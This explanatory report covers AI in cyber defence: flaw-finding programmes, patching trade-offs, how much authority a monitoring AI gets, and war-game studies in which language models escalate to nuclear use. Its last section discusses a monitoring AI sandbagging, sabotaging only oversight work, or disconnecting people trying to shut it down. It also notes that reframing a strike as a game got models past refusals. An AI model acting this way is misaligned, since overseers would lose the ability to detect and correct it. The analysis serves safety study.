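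*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared numerical risk estimates from panels of language models and of human experts. It is named after the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's reasoning and revise. The panels saw five hacking tasks. For each one, they estimated an attacker's chance of success if that task was the hardest the attacker's AI could solve. The chance without AI was 25%. The biggest gap was on a task called "Unbreakable", where the models' estimates were 51 to 61% and the experts' were 30 to 39%. The experts had noticed that this task was easier than the recorded time for solving it implied. The models may have treated that time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

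*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the high correlation between simulated and human experts in recent work promising. But estimates can correlate perfectly and still differ greatly in size. If people estimate three risks at 1%, 2% and 4%, and a model estimates them at 10%, 20% and 40%, the correlation is perfect. The report also notes that forecasting benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most here, and that nobody knows whether superforecasters can answer them either. For now, such estimates are more useful for ranking risks than for deciding how much to spend on one.

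### How wording changes the answer

A model's estimate can also depend on the question's phrasing. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding "Are you sure?" could make models abandon correct answers. It also cites evidence that a user's opinion can override a model's learned knowledge, whether or not the user claims expertise. Controlled experiments described in *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions, and even more so when the user writes in the first person. An engineer who types "I think this login is just the contractor working late" may therefore get a lower estimate than one who types "Is this login an attack?"

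Numbers have a similar effect, known as anchoring. According to *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), a number in the prompt can distort how many errors a model reports. An alert that mentions "three suspicious files" might therefore lead a model to report about three. Having the model make several estimates does not consistently reduce such biases, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which tested anchoring, hindsight and the use of base rates.

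Brooks's instruction to distrust both alarm and dismissal might reduce these effects. A user could easily test this by pasting the same article twice, once with "this terrifies me" and once with "this looks like hype", and comparing the scores. If the threat score drops from eight to five, the difference comes from the user's comment, since the article is the same.

### The same test for people

Human experts also have all of these weaknesses. They anchor on numbers, defer to colleagues and read the same newspapers. Harford recalls that when the psychologist Philip Tetlock checked experts' political and economic predictions against the outcomes, the experts barely did better than chance. No person has a tested record of predicting human extinction either. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI's assessment for a fault that the person replacing the AI also has.

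A fair comparison gives people and AI the same questions, evidence and time, and lets each work in its usual way. The Metaculus tournaments come close, but the superforecasters' old solo forecasts on ForecastBench do not. The realistic alternative to the simulated risk experts is often no estimate, since few organisations can spare a specialist for a month. People also use AI when they forecast. In an experiment with 991 participants, cited in the Metaculus review, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made human forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate.

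Researchers can ask a model the same question in 50 different wordings and measure how much the answer changes, whereas a person would remember the earlier versions. But thousands of organisations may rely on the same model, so a single bias could affect all of their assessments at once.

For common threats, an organisation can test whether its staff or its AI is the better judge. The water company could have its duty engineers and its monitoring AI each estimate the probability that each of the same 300 alerts was real, before anyone investigated, and compare their Brier scores afterwards. If enough of the alerts turned out to be real, the company would learn which is better at judging odd logins, but very little about which is better at judging the risk of a poisoned water supply.

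## Finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers use them

A company that fixes a flaw in its software before anyone attacks never has to judge whether an odd login is a break-in through that flaw. AI has come closest to this kind of defence in software security, largely because software is easy to experiment on. An AI system can copy a program, try to make the copy fail, and often show quickly that a suspected flaw is real.

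### From a flaw to an installed fix

Repairing a flaw takes five steps: finding it, confirming that it is real, writing a fix, testing that the fix works without breaking anything else, and installing it on every machine that runs the program. AI has made the first step much faster. It helps with the next three, but people still do much of the work. The timing of the last step depends mostly on when organisations can interrupt their systems, which is why the water company's twelfth pumping station had to wait until May.

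The largest public record of this work comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April with Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners (Anthropic, 2026). The partners could use Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking skill, to search their own software before attackers had a similar model. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

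The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. Anthropic's figures come from a survey of only some partners, and the company thinks they are too low. But outsiders can't check them, and a count of flaws found doesn't show how many the partners have fixed.

The record is more detailed for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic (2026) scans it with Mythos and other Claude models and publishes the results on a dashboard. The table compares the November counts with the 22 May counts, which come from Anthropic's progress report and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

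| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Maintainers are the people who look after an open-source program, often as volunteers. Between the two dates, Anthropic sent them about 21 reports a day and they fixed about three flaws a day. The number of reported but unfixed flaws rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Some of these reports were only weeks old in November, and maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so the share they eventually fix should be higher than 12%.

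Most of the 37,966 possible flaws have not reached a maintainer. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws, assess their severity and write reports, and by November they had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic calls this human review the step that limits the whole process. Sending everything straight to the maintainers would only shift the backlog to them, and several have already asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design fixes.

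Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic explains that these customers don't have to go through volunteers. It has since set up a fund with $35 million in Claude credits for open-source security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits can pay for an AI to draft fixes, but volunteers still need to find time to review them.

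Google and OpenAI have similar programmes. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, each reviewed by a person before submission. The same month, OpenAI announced that its agent Aardvark had found 92% of the known and planted flaws in a set of test programs. These figures are a year older than Anthropic's and measure different things, so they don't show which company's AI is best.

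### How many of the reports are right

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That is very good precision, though Anthropic's definition is generous. It counts a finding as correct if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't think it's worth fixing. Anthropic also prioritizes the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

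Claude is less good at judging how serious a flaw is. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared Claude's ratings with maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A maintainer who has time to fix ten flaws this month gets little help choosing them when nearly all are rated urgent.

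Anthropic now also offers open-source projects free scans whose results go to the maintainers without outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Even if all nine turn out to be real, only 44% of the reports will have been correct.

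Part of the reason may be that curl probably has few flaws left to find, since people have been looking for them for many years. If so, maintainers will have to review more reports for each real flaw as software becomes safer.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws matter, so it gains if people distrust a rival source. But some of its criticisms are easy to check. In November, for example, Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws listed only 217 as fixed, while the dashboard showed 629. Garrity had noticed a similar gap in September and could not explain it.

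Fixes need checking too. The Hacker News cites research by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new weaknesses. If an AI wrote ten times as many patches, maintainers would therefore have ten times as many to review, unless the review could be automated.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company specialising in mathematical methods for checking software, had Claude write proofs that programs cannot fail in certain ways, which is called *formal verification*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that this used to require years of expert effort. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Claude produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, pieces of code that many programs share.

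The work started with existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ inputs just ten bytes long, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 38 million years to try them all. A proof covers every input by showing from the program's instructions that none can lead to a crash.

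The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are too long for anyone to read. Nobody needs to, because a separate program, the proof checker, rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs an ideal job for language models. The checker is small and itself verified, so however often the model writes nonsense, an invalid proof will fail and the model will have to try again. The same would apply to a model that was trying to deceive its users. Claude's search for proofs also found bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years, and Claude had to patch some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

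The guarantee is narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that a program started from one of 239 test entry points will exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. They don't cover code that the tests never reach. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of processor that few laptops or servers use. The same library compiled for another processor would need its own proof.

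More importantly, software can do the wrong thing without crashing. One flaw that Mythos found, in the encryption library wolfSSL, would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. A program can accept a forged certificate and keep running normally, so a proof that it never crashes doesn't rule out such a flaw. To rule it out, somebody would have to define exactly which certificates the library should accept, and the checker can't verify that the definition is right. No proof about the water company's software would stop an intruder who logs in with a contractor's stolen password, because the software would be working as designed.

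### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the skill defenders use to find and fix flaws also lets attackers find and exploit them. Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders a head start, but it is much less clear who will benefit more once both sides have them.

Pessimists point out that defenders have to fix nearly everything, while an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has N serious flaws, defenders repair a share r of them, and an attacker has a probability a of finding any given flaw, independently of what the defenders find. The chance that the attacker finds at least one unrepaired flaw is:

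1 − (1 − a·(1 − r))^N

With 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each, the attacker succeeds 39% of the time even if defenders have repaired 90% of the flaws. If they have repaired 99%, the figure drops to 5%.

Optimists reply that defenders can search first and that, if both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws. Attackers would then also miss most of the flaws that defenders overlook. Correlated errors make agreement among five chatbots about a threat less reliable, but here they help the defence.

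This argument works only if defenders fix what they find. Suppose they find 90% of the flaws but fix only one in eight of those, roughly the share of reported flaws that open-source maintainers had fixed by November. Then r is about 11%, and the attacker's chance of success is about 99%. The similarity between models now helps the attacker, because the flaws that defenders have found but not fixed are those another model is most likely to find.

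Other people appear to be finding these flaws too. Garrity's September analysis identified 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between early September and early November, the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two to more than 1,600, though some of these may be repeats within Anthropic's own list. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may already be able to find much of what is in the queue.

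Anthropic is worried about this period, in which AI finds flaws faster than people patch them. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced further help for infrastructure operators and open-source projects, and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Known attacks so far give the pessimists little support. VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. Garrity thinks this undermines the claim that Mythos-class models are so dangerous. But flaws usually aren't published until they're fixed, so the 442 leave out most of those still waiting for a fix, and nobody can count attacks that victims haven't noticed. A fairer test would compare these flaws with others of the same age and severity found without AI.

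Scanning the same program with each new model would also help show whether its serious flaws are running out. If the successor to Mythos finds only a handful in Firefox, they are, and defenders who keep up with repairs will eventually have little left to fix. Mozilla's results so far suggest otherwise, since a more capable model found far more flaws than the previous one. The pessimists' case would be stronger if attackers increasingly used flaws before any fix existed, or if the time between a flaw's publication and the first attack kept falling faster than the time needed to install a fix. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that attackers have become much quicker since 2018.

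### When the weakness is in the encryption

Fixing weak encryption does not protect data that an attacker has already copied, so a late fix can be useless. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that several AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The agencies added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to *quantum-resistant* encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

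The NSA also called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Reuters' *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible if the danger lies mainly in the future. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data, hoping to decrypt it once the AI methods mature. If a spy copies a hospital's encrypted records in 2026 and the hospital replaces its encryption in 2028, the spy can still read the old records in 2030.

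The companies' warning is a good example of proactive defence, because it reached the government before any known attack. Its value is hard to judge, since neither the companies nor the agencies have disclosed what the discoveries are. A few days later, Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency had gone further and was considering tighter restrictions. A halt might mean that attackers learn of a weakness later, unless researchers elsewhere find it first, but defenders would also learn later which systems they need to replace.

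### Damage from hurried repairs

Pressure to install fixes quickly can cause harm. Within about a week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the NSA. According to the Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. The US government saw no sign that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a failure during a server upgrade.

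The Associated Press also described the race to patch flaws that AI had found as a possible source of new glitches. The NSA outage is the only one that an official, the director of national intelligence, directly attributed to such patching. One case is not enough to show that AI is making outages more common. A fair count would also have to include the attacks that the same patches prevented, which are much harder to observe than outages.

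The most damaging failure of this kind happened before the current rush, on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update meant to help its software recognise new attacks. An error in the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them one at a time.

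The update did so much damage because the software had deep access to each machine and CrowdStrike sent the update to all its customers at once. If it had gone to 1% of those machines first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped there. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates. A monitoring AI that installs fixes across thousands of organisations would have the same kind of access, so it would also need to release them in stages.

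Testing a fix for longer makes it less likely to cause damage, but leaves the flaw open to attack in the meantime. Another day of testing is worthwhile if the expected damage it prevents is greater than the expected loss from an attack that day. Suppose a water company's fix has a 2% chance of stopping the pumps, which would cost $3 million, and another day of testing would cut that chance to 1%. Waiting then saves $30,000 on average. If there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker will use the flaw that day and cause a loss of $10 million, waiting costs $10,000 on average, so the company should run the tests.

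If AI makes such an attack ten times as likely, waiting costs $100,000 and the company should install the fix at once. AI could also shorten the tests, which would lower that cost. Until then, the company can install the fix at one station, watch the pumps for an hour, and then do the others.

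## How much the system may do without a person

How much a system should do alone depends largely on whether its action can be undone and whether a person could act in time instead. If a fix stops the pumps at one station, the water company can usually remove it and start them again. But nobody could undo the mistake if a monitoring AI erased a server that it had wrongly identified as taken over by an intruder.

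### Four levels of authority

For any particular action, an organisation can give a monitoring AI one of four levels of authority:

| Authority | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The system raises an alert and a person decides what to do | The water company's system messages the duty engineer |
| Recommend | The system proposes a specific action and waits for approval | A Palo Alto Networks service finds a software flaw and suggests a fix |
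| Take a reversible step and report it | The system acts at once and a person can undo it | Nvidia's platform quarantines a suspicious AI agent |
| Take an irreversible step | The system acts and nobody can undo it | A system erases a server or launches a missile |

The same system can have different authority over different actions. The water company lets its monitoring AI suspend an account but only recommend disconnecting a station.

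Nvidia launched the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. Euronews' *Nvidia launches platform to quarantine rogue AI agents in 'milliseconds'* (2026) gives the speed of a quarantine, but a buyer would also need to know how often the platform quarantines agents that have done nothing wrong.

Part of the platform uses fixed rules to prevent harmful actions, without any AI judgement. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes the software that runs the agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, and a separate program called a supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests against the company's policy. The supervisor can let an agent read a database but not change it. It also keeps the real passwords and adds them to a request only after the checks, so the agent has no password to leak. Because the supervisor runs outside the agent, nothing the agent writes can change the policy. Quarantine is more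 useful for behaviour that the policy allows but looks wrong in context, such as an agent opening every customer's file when its task concerns only one.

Whether people can really reverse a step depends on what it interrupts. Quarantining an agent that is drafting a report delays the report by a few minutes, but quarantining one halfway through moving a hospital's patient records could leave doctors without them overnight, and releasing the agent in the morning would not undo a wrong dose. Similarly, withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update did not restart the computers it had crashed.

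It helps if an automatic step expires by itself. For example, US exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. Nobody has to approve the halt or remember to end it.

### When approval comes too late

Some attacks may be over before anyone can approve a response, so requiring approval can amount to not responding. Suppose malicious software infects one machine, and the number of infected machines then doubles every minute. If an engineer takes ten minutes to wake up, read the alert and approve isolating the first machine, more than a thousand machines will be infected by then.

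Security companies measured some very fast attacks in 2026. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes one that CrowdStrike traced inside an Argentine healthcare organisation. The network's defences blocked the attacker's AI agent, and 29 seconds later the agent tried another route, aimed at the server that manages logins for the whole network. Seventeen minutes after that, it had extracted five password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that attackers can often crack or reuse. The attacker broke into at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations.

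Microsoft warned in October that AI had cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft*). In *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026), CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers describes whole intrusions that take minutes and says the company tracked 26 attackers using AI agents in 30 days.

These may not be typical attacks. CrowdStrike could watch the Argentine agents at work because the attacker had left the software that ran them exposed online, and more careful attackers may work differently. Rapid7, another security company, reports that people still run most of the attacks it tracks, and that attackers take three days on average to start exploiting a severe flaw. Three days is plenty of time for a person to approve a response, though often too little to install a fix everywhere.

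In December, the security firm Miggo and Amazon's cloud division put this window at hours rather than days. *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later* (Stevens, 2026) reports their advice to mitigate first and patch later. A company might, for example, switch off the vulnerable feature until it has tested the patch. This step is usually reversible, so it is a good candidate for a system to take alone.

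Even in a fast attack, a company may be able to keep human approval. The Argentine agent had the hashes 17 minutes after it changed its route. A manual investigation takes 30 minutes by Elastic's figure, so one that began at the route change would have finished 13 minutes too late. A three-minute investigation by Elastic's AI agents would have left about 14 minutes for a person to read the result and approve a response. A control room with staff on duty could do that, but a company whose only engineer is asleep might not.

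The company can also decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. A monitoring AI could use a shorter version of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unresolved alerts. It would message the engineer, wait five minutes, and isolate the server unless she objected.

### Applying the rule for acting

The threshold for responding is C / (C + L), where C is the cost of a needless response and L the loss that a needed one prevents. Suppose isolating a server costs two staff-hours if it turns out to be needless and saves 400 if it was needed. The system should then act above a probability of:

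2 / (2 + 400) ≈ 0.5%

At exactly that probability, the system isolates 200 healthy servers for every compromised one. Isolating the healthy servers wastes 400 hours, the same amount that isolating the compromised one saves.

Now suppose the system could erase the server instead. Erasing a compromised server also saves 400 hours, but erasing a healthy one costs 400 hours of rebuilding. The threshold is then:

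400 / (400 + 400) = 50%

If the system estimates a 20% chance of a break-in, it should isolate the server but not erase it. Staff can investigate while the server is cut off. If they become 95% sure that an intruder was there, they can erase the server, and will have lost little by waiting. An irreversible step is therefore rarely urgent if a reversible one can contain the threat first.

We can use the same figures to work out when human approval is worth the delay. Suppose 5% of alarms are real. An engineer always judges them correctly, but she answers in time to stop only 60% of real attacks. The table gives the average staff-hours saved per alarm, not counting her time.

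| Step | System acts alone | Engineer approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the server | 0.05 × 400 − 0.95 × 2 = 18.1 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 400 = 12 |
| Erase the server | 0.05 × 400 − 0.95 × 400 = −360 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 400 = 12 |

Requiring the engineer's approval for isolation is better only if she answers in time for more than about 90% of real attacks, but requiring it for erasure is far better even if she is often late. These figures overstate the benefit of approval if she approves without checking, because that delays the response without adding protection.

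### Three false alarms of nuclear attack

Launching nuclear missiles in response to a warning is the most extreme irreversible step. A launch would mainly save the country's own missiles from being destroyed on the ground, since it would not stop the incoming ones, whereas a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. C is therefore much larger than L, so the threshold is close to certainty. Supporters of a rapid launch reply that being ready for one deters an attack, but that is a reason to have the option, not to use it on weak evidence.

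During the Cold War, people had minutes to judge at least three serious false alarms of missile attack. A missile from the other superpower's territory would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast might take ten or less.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system, and the same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a launch, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighter jets had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

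On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. While bomber crews started their engines, officers called NORAD, whose sensors had detected nothing, and established within minutes that there was no attack. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been inserting digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. It caused another false alarm three days later.

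On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Ground radar could not yet confirm it, because any missiles would still have been below its horizon. Petrov reported a malfunction because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later described the decision as 50-50. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the glow of rocket engines.

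In 1979 and 1980, officers discovered the errors by checking sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment. A program could have made the same comparison, so these cases are better evidence for the value of independent sensors than of human judgement. Petrov had no second sensor, so he relied on his general understanding of how a nuclear war would start, which the warning system lacked. But the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles.

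Three false alarms that didn't lead to a launch are too few to show how reliable people are. If officers believed one false alarm in five and launched, they would still get through three without launching about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). If they believed half of them, the chance would still be one in eight. The record is also biased, because a false alarm that led to a launch might have left few people to record it. And as far as anyone knows, no American president or Soviet leader had to decide whether to launch in any of these cases, so they offer no evidence about what a leader would have decided.

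All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models may still shape the assessments and options that leaders see.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested how language models behave in charge of a country by having them play war games. Eight copies of a model each ran an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each day they chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention a simulation.

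All five models tested showed some escalation, even when the game started without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7%. These models are now very old, but the experiment set the pattern for later experiments.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, 21 games in all. The games used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike.

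In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities, described in words without numerical ranking. Payne also added accidents. Once a model was at least threatening nuclear use, each action had a 5 to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

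In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear strikes, meaning limited strikes on military targets. In 76%, at least one side went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
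| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The first row may overstate actual use, because a model that threatened cities without firing anything also counts as having passed the tactical level. The last row includes accidents. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately, but both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, it had chosen a less severe action that an accident escalated.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. At most, they fought less hard or returned to their starting positions. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

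GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. In nine games that could run for up to 40 turns, it passed the tactical level only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In the other 12 games, which had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it passed the tactical level every time and won 75% of its games. In one of these, it was mostly restrained for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical strikes, which it called "strictly limited", but an accident turned them into an all-out attack. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the longer games would have thought it very cautious.

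### How far the games apply to real decisions

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a side won by gaining enough territory. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards nuclear weapons. In one, the models were told that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike. A model that followed its instructions well might therefore have escalated more than one that followed them badly. Nobody ran the same game with human leaders, so the results don't show whether people would have been more careful under these rules.

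A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that an AI's goal affects whether it escalates. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put two AI-run nuclear powers into a border crisis and let them set their own aims. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their models also wrote their own moves instead of picking from a list, so either difference could explain why they escalated less than Payne's.

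*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the training data. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others. Much less has been written about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Panda and Reddie also point out that such games are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis.

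Calling a decision a game can change what a model will do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model in a real command post might therefore be more cautious than it was in Payne's games, but an operator might make it less cautious by describing a real crisis as an exercise.

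A real command also includes other people. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", though he adds that models already advise human strategists. Jensen and colleagues tested something closer to this advisory role. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, in many versions, and asked each model five times to recommend one of five actions. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and nearly all of these recommended threats. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

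Payne's 95% is much higher than this partly because it counts whole games, not single decisions. If two players each made 16 decisions, about the average length of Payne's games, and chose to use nuclear weapons 1.9% of the time, at least one would use them in 46% of games. A monitoring AI that makes thousands of decisions a day has the same problem, since even a very rare bad choice will eventually happen.

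The models' advice was also inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, even though only the order of the options changed. A leader who asked once would not know whether asking again would change the advice.

These experiments can't show what a monitoring AI would do in a real emergency, but they suggest what to test before giving it more authority. The AI will have a goal, such as stopping the intruder, and often a deadline, and both may make a model act more drastically. The water company could give its system the same alert 200 times in a copy of its network, adding in half the runs that the intruder will reach the chemical dosing controls in four minutes. If the system tries to disconnect the station much more often in those runs, the company should check whether the evidence justifies the extra attempts, and keep the permission to disconnect in a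 program the model can't change.

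## Whether the monitoring AI can itself be trusted

The water company knows that disconnecting a station is the action to worry about, so it can deny its monitoring AI permission to do that. A misaligned monitoring AI would be harder to guard against, because it could do harm just by not reporting a threat.

Using AI to monitor AI is partly circular. One reason to monitor AI systems is that they may pursue aims their developers did not intend. But the monitor is also an AI system, often built by the same companies with the same training methods, so it may have the same fault. A very simple monitor avoids this problem but may not understand what a sophisticated agent is doing. The monitor also needs access to logs, credentials and controls, which an intruder would want.

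Relying on AI to guard against AI is less of a problem when the threat is people misusing it. A model that looks for criminals on a bank's network will make mistakes, but there is no obvious reason it would help the criminals. The problem is most serious when AI monitors other AI, especially copies of itself or closely related models. Late in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and the UK AI Security Institute found that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor.

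### Carlsmith's three objections

The argument about two feedback loops comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*. He wants people to try very hard to use AI for safety work, but he also sets out three basic objections to doing so.

Carlsmith's first objection is that people may be unable to tell whether the AI has done the work well. In a follow-up essay, he distinguishes between checking work and checking the process that produced it. If a monitoring AI reports a software flaw, an engineer can reproduce the flaw. But if it reports that nothing happened overnight, there is almost nothing to check, and the engineer has to rely on what she knows about the AI. She would usually have good reason to think a human colleague was trying to do the job properly, but she has less evidence of this for an AI.

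The second objection is that an AI that seeks power might do most of its work well and sabotage only the part that helps people control AI. It might also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability. Suppose a monitoring AI catches 99% of attacks by people and ignores every attack by a misaligned AI. If one attack in 1,000 comes from a misaligned AI, the overall detection rate is still 98.9%, so the sabotage would be very hard to detect from that rate alone.

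The third objection is that an AI with enough ability and authority to help much might also be able to take over. For example, a monitoring AI that is allowed to disconnect other systems from the network could disconnect the people trying to shut it down.

These problems can occur separately. An AI with no bad aims can still do poor work that nobody knows how to check. But they make each other worse, since sabotage is easier when people can't judge the work.

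### The "sweet spot"

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a stage when AI is capable enough to radically improve safety but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, he thinks this may be the best stage to do it, because they could use the extra time to have AI do safety work. Better precautions make the stage last longer, since the same model is less dangerous if it has fewer options.

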